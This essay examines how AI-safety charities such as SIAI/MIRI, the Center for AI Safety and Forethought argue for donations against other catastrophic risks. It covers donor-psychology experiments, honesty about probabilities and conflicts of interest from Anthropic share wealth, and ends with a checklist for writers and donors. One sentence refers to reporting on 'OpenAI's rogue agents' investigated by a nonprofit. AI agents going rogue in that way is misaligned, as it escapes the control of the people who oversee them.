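A year later, Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans, who ran a mobile software company, offered to match donations up to $125,000. MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010) addresses readers interested in "optimal philanthropy", meaning the greatest expected benefit to humanity per dollar. SIAI argued that machines more intelligent than people could change the world as much as human intelligence had, so working for a good outcome was an extraordinary chance to make a difference. Donors had to infer that a small institute could influence such a change, and that work on disease or war would do less good per dollar. They met the target in a month and SIAI raised $250,000, according to MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011).

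That February, Karnofsky asked SIAI's staff about their funding needs and concluded that they were not yet asking GiveWell to recommend them to new donors. He still wanted to know whether to tell existing donors that SIAI was, in stock market terms, a "hold" or a "sell". SIAI had just encouraged the public to see it as optimal philanthropy, but it was not yet ready for an outside evaluator to test that claim.

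The third campaign, *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), was the appeal that quoted Peter Thiel. In it, SIAI listed among its plans for the coming year "well-researched documents making the case for existential risk reduction as optimal philanthropy", so donors in 2011 gave before they could read the full argument. The promised documents would also not have shown why donors should choose AI over other risks, because a case for reducing existential risk in general supports work on engineered pandemics as well as AI. The following year, Karnofsky was still complaining that SIAI had not clearly answered basic objections.

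In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a statement placing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It has 22 words and no numbers, so the hundreds of researchers and executives who signed it did not have to agree on how likely AI was to cause extinction or what to do about it.

The comparison is loose because the centre named *extinction* from AI but pandemics and nuclear war in general, and most pandemics and many nuclear wars would leave survivors. "Alongside" also doesn't mean that the risks are equally large. Governments already accept responsibility for dealing with pandemics and nuclear war, and listing AI with them encourages readers to see it the same way. Some donors will take the AI executives' signatures as an admission against the executives' own interest, while others will take them as advertising for how powerful the companies' products are.

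The Center for AI Safety now builds on the statement in its donation appeal, *Help us mitigate AI risks*. The centre tells readers that experts have compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics or nuclear war, but that AI safety research is still "highly neglected". Donors have to infer that their next dollar would do more good if spent on an equally serious but more neglected problem. That would follow if the problems were equally serious and equally hard to solve, but the signatories claimed neither. The centre doesn't quantify how neglected the research is. A few years ago it hardly needed to, but private funders now expect to give well over a billion dollars in 2026, so naming the kinds of research that still lack money would help.

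Giving What We Can, a community of people who donate a share of their income, lets donors give without choosing between risks. In *You can help reduce the greatest risks to humanity*, it asks for gifts to a single Risks and Resilience Fund that covers unsafe AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Its research team evaluates specialist funds and divides the money among them every quarter. Donors have to trust the team both to pick good grantmakers and to divide the money sensibly between the risks. The appeal does not include a breakdown by risk, so someone who gives mainly because of nuclear war cannot tell how much of a $100 gift will go towards preventing one. The arrangement suits people who know they won't do the research themselves.

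Tyler John of the Effective Institutions Project writes for much richer donors. His guide, *The Foundation Layer*, is a philanthropic strategy for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and he manages a fund that follows it. The fund pays for alignment research, defence against pandemics, technology to check that countries keep to AI treaties, and audits and other measures to stop a few people from using AI to concentrate power. These categories help donors who have already chosen AI decide how to divide a large gift. Donors who are still weighing AI against antibiotic resistance would have to look in the guide's chapters for the case for choosing AI.

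### MIRI's 2025 fundraiser

In its December 2025 fundraiser, its first in six years, MIRI did not compare AI with any other risk. MIRI (2025) quoted the warning from Yudkowsky and Soares's book that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". It added that they did not mean this as hyperbole, and that people could still prevent it because superintelligence did not yet exist.

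A warning that strong implies that AI risk ranks above other catastrophic risks. If extinction is the default outcome and only a few years away, pandemics and nuclear war matter mainly if they come sooner. But the argument works only for readers who accept that extinction is nearly certain by default. A reader who puts the risk at 3 per cent can't learn from the appeal whether MIRI is still a good use of money. Even a fully convinced reader has to infer that more public communication and treaty drafting would make a worldwide halt noticeably more likely.

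MIRI was much more specific about its finances. It expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and end it with $10 million in reserve, and its middle estimate for its 2026 budget was $8 million. It wanted two years of reserves, or $16 million, so it asked for $6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would provide $1.6 million of that if donors gave at least as much, which left $4.4 million for donors to give. Donors could work out from these figures that MIRI already had enough money for about 15 months, so their gifts would pay for growth and a longer planning horizon rather than keep the institute open.

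As evidence that its new approach was working, MIRI cited a bestselling book, interviews with millions of views, and members of Congress who had said the book influenced their thinking. It admitted it was too early to be confident about the book's effect. It apparently did not know which arguments and kinds of communication worked, since it wanted to hire someone to measure this.

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1,802,437. This was 41 per cent of what MIRI had hoped to get from them. The full $1.6 million match brought the total to $3,402,437, or 57 per cent of the target. MIRI still called it the strongest fundraiser in its history.

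The money came from a fairly small group of 350 donors, who gave 71 per cent of it on or after 25 December, including $582,427 on the last day of the year. The 155 returning donors gave about $7,200 each on average, and the 195 new ones about $3,500. Then, in early 2026, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to complete the target and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, which together came to about seven times what the other 350 had given.

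Neither the shortfall nor the $10 million shows whether the absolute warning worked, because many other things could have affected donations. MIRI had changed its mission since its last fundraiser and had just published a famous book. Cryptocurrency prices, on which several of its past donors' fortunes depended, were falling. A matching offer and a tax-year deadline encouraged people to give in December whatever the message. Nobody knows what the same donors would have done if MIRI had told them that AI was ten times as dangerous as engineered pandemics.

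Comparing fundraisers from different years has the same problem. MIRI's 2015 summer fundraiser for technical research raised $631,957 from 263 people. The 2025 appeal raised nearly three times as much from a third more people, but by then AI had become widely known and many people who worked on it had become rich.

To find out which message works, a charity would have to send different versions to randomly chosen groups. If 2 per cent of the people who got one version gave money, and 2.5 per cent of those who got another, the charity would need to send each version to nearly 14,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. MIRI has had 4,872 contributors in its entire history, according to its *Top Contributors*. Comparing the amounts people gave would be harder still, because one very rich donor could decide the result.

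A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked for a list of MIRI's recent outputs and what each had cost. Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI but was giving his own view, replied that some donors want to buy a known product, while others are happy to fund people who will try many odd things, most of which will fail. He said MIRI was asking only the second group. The commenter pointed out that other charities with changeable plans still explain which projects succeeded and why, and asked why a rational funder should prefer MIRI to them.

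Sabien then cited the book and MIRI's older research on the theory of agents as clear successes, and a large research push in 2020 and 2021 as a good bet that produced essentially nothing. Candour about a failure is useful to donors, and it would have been more useful in the appeal itself. But he could not offer a way to predict how well the next projects would do, so donors still had to rely on their opinion of the people.

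Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) is closer to what the questioner wanted. Forethought asked for $3.9 million to fund an expanded budget until June 2027, and said $2.4 million would cover its existing plans. The expanded budget for 2026 was $1 million larger than the basic one and would pay for about three more full-time staff and more events and fellowships. Forethought also named two outside organisations that had evaluated it. These details show a donor who has already chosen AI what an extra gift would buy, but they don't help a donor compare AI with pandemics.

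### What experiments show about the message

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested how people think about extinction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with about 2,500 participants from Britain and the United States. In a version of Derek Parfit's comparison, participants considered three outcomes, which were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone ranks these from best to worst in that order. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

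Fewer than a quarter of people in the standard version chose the second difference, as Parfit did. The share rose to between 40 and 50 per cent when the researchers asked about zebras instead of humans, described a catastrophe that sterilised people instead of killing them, or prompted participants to think about the long-term consequences. It reached about three-quarters when the researchers told participants that survivors would build a far better world than today's. People apparently think first of the immediate suffering and death, which makes the death of 80 per cent of people seem nearly as bad as the death of everyone.

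A fundraiser who writes that AI could kill everyone, while a pandemic would kill only most people, can therefore expect many readers to care little about the difference. The fundraiser can explain what later generations would lose if humanity went extinct, or drop the distinction and focus on the lives of people alive today. Describing a wonderful future was the most effective option in the experiment, but participants had to take that future as given, and donors have no guarantee that it would happen.

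In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the objection, made by Gebru and others, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms, which remained much greater than their concern about catastrophe.

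The study is good evidence that a fundraiser can talk about extinction without making readers indifferent to biased software. But donors who worry about both problems still have to divide their money between them. The study measured opinions just after participants had read some headlines, so it doesn't show how foundations divide their grants or which bills legislatures spend their time on.

Most experiments on actual gifts have involved other causes. In 2007, the economists Dean Karlan and John List reported a trial in which an American political charity wrote to about 50,000 past donors. Mentioning a matching grant increased the share who gave by 22 per cent and the money raised per letter by 19 per cent. Offering two or three dollars for each dollar given worked no better than offering one. So matching probably helped SIAI and MIRI whatever else their appeals contained, which is another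 reason not to attribute the money they raised to the argument.

Karlan and Daniel Wood later tested whether evidence of effectiveness brings in more money. Freedom from Hunger, an anti-poverty charity, sent its donors a story about one woman it had helped, and added a summary of scientific research on its programme to some of the letters. Overall, adding the research made no difference. Among recent donors, however, those who had made large gifts before became more likely to give, while those who had made small ones gave less. If AI charities' donors are similar, a page of calculations might attract a foundation but put off someone giving $50.

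Many donors may see little point in comparing causes. In a 2020 study by Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, members of the public estimated that the best charities for the global poor help about 1.5 times as much per dollar as average ones, while experts estimated about 100 times as much. Someone who thinks charities are about equally effective has little reason to read a ranking of causes, so the writer may first have to explain why the choice matters.

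None of these trials measured gifts to an AI safety charity, but they suggest what to test. A charity with a mailing list of 30,000 could run a trial like Karlan and List's for very little money.

### Honesty when everything is at stake

Sinick's *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) mainly warns that overconfidence would put people off the whole subject. He argued that talking about existential risk wins people over only if they find the speaker credible. People who have heard a claim they find unbelievable may also be harder for the next person to reach, even with a better argument.

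Sinick's main example was Yudkowsky's confidence that his own work was extraordinarily important. Sinick pointed out that people can believe their charity is the best use of money without being confident of it, and can tell donors about both the belief and the uncertainty.

One reply to Sinick was that softening a sincere belief would be manipulative. If Yudkowsky made modest claims in public, newcomers who later discovered his bolder ones would reasonably suspect him of hiding his views. The reply is a good objection to disguising a belief, but Sinick was also questioning whether the belief had enough support. A charity whose leaders think extinction is nearly certain should tell donors so. It should also tell them that many specialists who take the danger seriously put the risk far lower, because donors who find that out later will feel misled.

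Commenters on MIRI's 2025 appeal raised a similar problem. One accused the institute's defenders of retreating, when challenged, from the claim that superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone to the milder claim that it will be hard to make safe. Sabien rightly said that the two claims don't conflict, but the stronger claim needs more evidence, and a donor persuaded only of the milder one has not yet accepted the claim in the appeal.

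Sinick later wrote in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* that mistakes in his series of posts had damaged his credibility with the people he hoped to influence, and that he should have written with their point of view in mind. In 2014 he added that his picture of SIAI had been somewhat unrepresentative, though he still thought his concerns were legitimate.

Fundraisers have an incentive to exaggerate because they receive the gifts that a bold claim brings in but seldom hear from the readers it puts off. If one AI charity's wild estimate convinces a foundation that the field is unserious, every other AI charity also loses a possible funder. Organisations that share a reputation therefore have good reason to correct each other's figures in public, even though doing so is awkward.

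Urgency creates another difficulty. One reader of SIAI's summer 2011 appeal objected to phrases such as "Now is your chance", which he thought created an artificial sense of urgency, but he donated anyway. Another thought it absurd to complain about ordinary fundraising techniques. Most charities, however, do not combine those techniques with claims about the fate of humanity. The first commenter to report a gift had sent $5,100, the entire balance of a bank account. This alarmed other readers until they learned that the donor had planned for it. The donor still had a Netflix subscription and had given 26 per cent of gross income the year before.

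Donors can't tell how much giving is enough from the argument that all of humanity's future is at stake, and an anxious reader may give more than they can afford. A charity can suggest a share of income, as Giving What We Can does with its 10 per cent pledge, and can check with the donor before accepting a gift that looks like their savings.

Matching offers can overstate how much a donor's gift adds. SIAI told donors in 2011 that they could "double" their impact, which is true only if the sponsors would otherwise have kept their money or spent it on something useless. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would not have paid MIRI's 2025 match without matching gifts, but it would presumably have given unused money to other projects, many of them in AI safety. Donors also gave $202,437 more than MIRI needed to claim the full $1.6 million, so losing any one gift smaller than that would not have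 reduced the match. Nobody could have known this on 30 December, but "your gift may help us to secure a match" would have been accurate for every donor, unlike "your gift will be doubled".

Britain's Code of Fundraising Practice forbids fundraisers to mislead by omission or exaggeration, or to criticise other organisations unfairly. Neither rule prevents an honest ranking of causes. A writer can argue that the next dollar does more good in AI safety than in malaria prevention, show the calculation, and acknowledge that the malaria figure rests on much better evidence. Calling bed nets a waste of money would be false, and it would antagonise the donors who care most about effectiveness. The comparison is fairer if it uses the strongest rival programme rather than a weak one, and if someone who works there checks the figures before publication.

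Fundraisers may fear that admitting uncertainty will cost them money. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested how uncertainty affects trust in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of which ran on the BBC News website. When a statistic came with a numerical range, readers recognised that it was less certain, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Vague verbal warnings reduced trust more. The statistics covered subjects such as unemployment and migration, where the ranges are narrow, so the result may not apply to a risk that could be anywhere from 0.4 to 25 per cent. It still suggests that "between 0.4 and 3 per cent, depending on whom you ask" expresses doubt better than "of course, nobody really knows".

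### Fortunes from AI companies

Many potential donors became much richer in November 2026, when Anthropic went public at $83 a share, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, divides the charitable money into several parts. The table gives the value of each part at the offer price.

| Source of the money | Approximate value at $83 a share | How firm it is |
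|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | The company has transferred the shares but has set no timetable for grants |
| Shares pledged by employees | $20 billion | An estimate; many employees cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| The company's match for those shares | $46 billion | An estimate that depends on how much employees pledge |
| The seven founders' pledge of 80 per cent of their shares | $112 billion | Not legally binding; the founders can revoke it |

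The founders' pledge is the largest item and the least certain. The founders have not decided on dates, amounts or recipients, and they may be unable to sell some of their shares for a year. The pledge's value also depends on Anthropic's. It was worth about $38 billion in February, when investors valued the company at $380 billion (Transformer, *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*). By October it was worth close to $80 billion at the latest private price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). A price that rose this quickly can fall as quickly, so a charity would be unwise to hire staff in the expectation of this money.

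Even one per cent of the four items together is about $2.5 billion, more than all the main AI safety funders expected to give in 2026. But Anthropic's staff may prefer other causes, and other charities have been preparing to ask them for money. KSL reports that GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has built a supply chain for mobile phones so it can enrol many more recipients quickly. Peter Singer called the new wealth a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. The director of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, has met a couple of Anthropic employees but thinks his contacts with philanthropic advisers may matter more.

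Donors who have spent years training AI models are already familiar with the idea that AI might be dangerous, so they need a different appeal from the general public. GiveDirectly can tell them how many households a million dollars will reach by next summer. An AI safety charity competing for the same gift has to explain what it would do with the money that it cannot do now, and why one of the donor's rich colleagues won't fund it anyway.

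The money also creates conflicts of interest. Under Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026, some outside reviewers of its safety claims must have no financial interest in the company. Yet Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits best placed to do such reviews. Karnofsky, an outside critic of SIAI in its early years, now works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares but gets half its budget from the company's staff would still have a reason not to publish a report that would sharply reduce the shares' value.

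Donors can also shape the field without asking for anything. Transformer suggests that groups such as PauseAI and MIRI, which want to stop the work that made these donors rich, will probably see little of the money. Transformer discloses in the article that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving. Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. A refusal alone is weak evidence of that, because funders also turn down groups whose plans they think will fail. But if money for research grows tenfold and money for campaigns against the companies does not, the field's priorities will shift even if every donor is sincere.

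The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes a further risk. If independent investigators are funded from AI shares, their budgets will shrink when those shares fall, perhaps just after an accident that needs investigating. So far, Moskovitz's Facebook fortune has provided most of the money for Redwood Research's work on the Hugging Face attack, and Alexander Berger insists that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

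Some funders have adopted safeguards. Manifund reports that the Astralis Foundation, which pools gifts from more than a dozen donors, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Transformer had named it among the likely recipients of donations from Anthropic's staff. The rule is easy to check, but it cuts Astralis off from the fastest-growing source of money in the field, and it still allows gifts from investors who own shares in AI companies but don't work for one.

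Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in AI and biosecurity companies. In October 2026 it announced that by default it would donate its stakes in them to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it would not profit from the policies it funds. Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Moskovitz and Tuna had already moved their own Anthropic shares to a nonprofit they have not named. Giving the shares away removes the prospect of private gain, but not the influence of friendships, former colleagues or the wish to see an early bet succeed, so donors still have reason to ask who decides on grants that affect those companies.

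### Foundations that fund AI work for other reasons

Some large donors to AI work are not interested in extinction risk. In October 2025, ten foundations led by the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network announced Humanity AI, a coalition that plans to spend $500 million over five years. The plans described in EPIC's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI* (2025) include ways for underrepresented people to influence the development of AI and a grant for EPIC's own work on data privacy.

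These foundations have not asked how AI compares with pandemics. They already fund AI work because of AI's effects on democracy, jobs and culture, and would want to know how a project gives ordinary people more say over the technology. An AI safety charity that campaigns for independent audits or whistleblower protection could honestly apply, since such laws would help with present harms as well as catastrophic ones. It should describe the same project to both kinds of funder. If it promises Humanity AI that auditors will look for discrimination, but tells a longtermist donor that they will look only for signs of AI takeover, one funder will not get what it was promised.

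### A checklist

For writers:

1. Measure every risk in the same way, whether in deaths per year, deaths in the worst case or the chance of extinction, and over the same period.
2. Name the person or group behind each probability, with the year, and include a respectable estimate that is lower than yours.
3. Compare your work with the strongest programme on the rival risk, and ask somebody there to check what you have written.
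4. Explain what the next $10,000 or $1 million would pay for, and what you would do without it.
5. Describe one project that failed and what you changed afterwards.
6. Disclose any large donor with a stake in an AI company, and the exact terms of any match.

For donors:

1. Decide how much you can afford before you read the deadline.
2. Replace the charity's probability with one ten times lower and see whether you would still give.
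3. Ask a good pandemic or global health charity the same questions, and compare the answers.
4. Find out who else is likely to fund the project if you don't.
5. Ask what the charity expects to have achieved in a year, write it down, and look at it again before you renew the gift.
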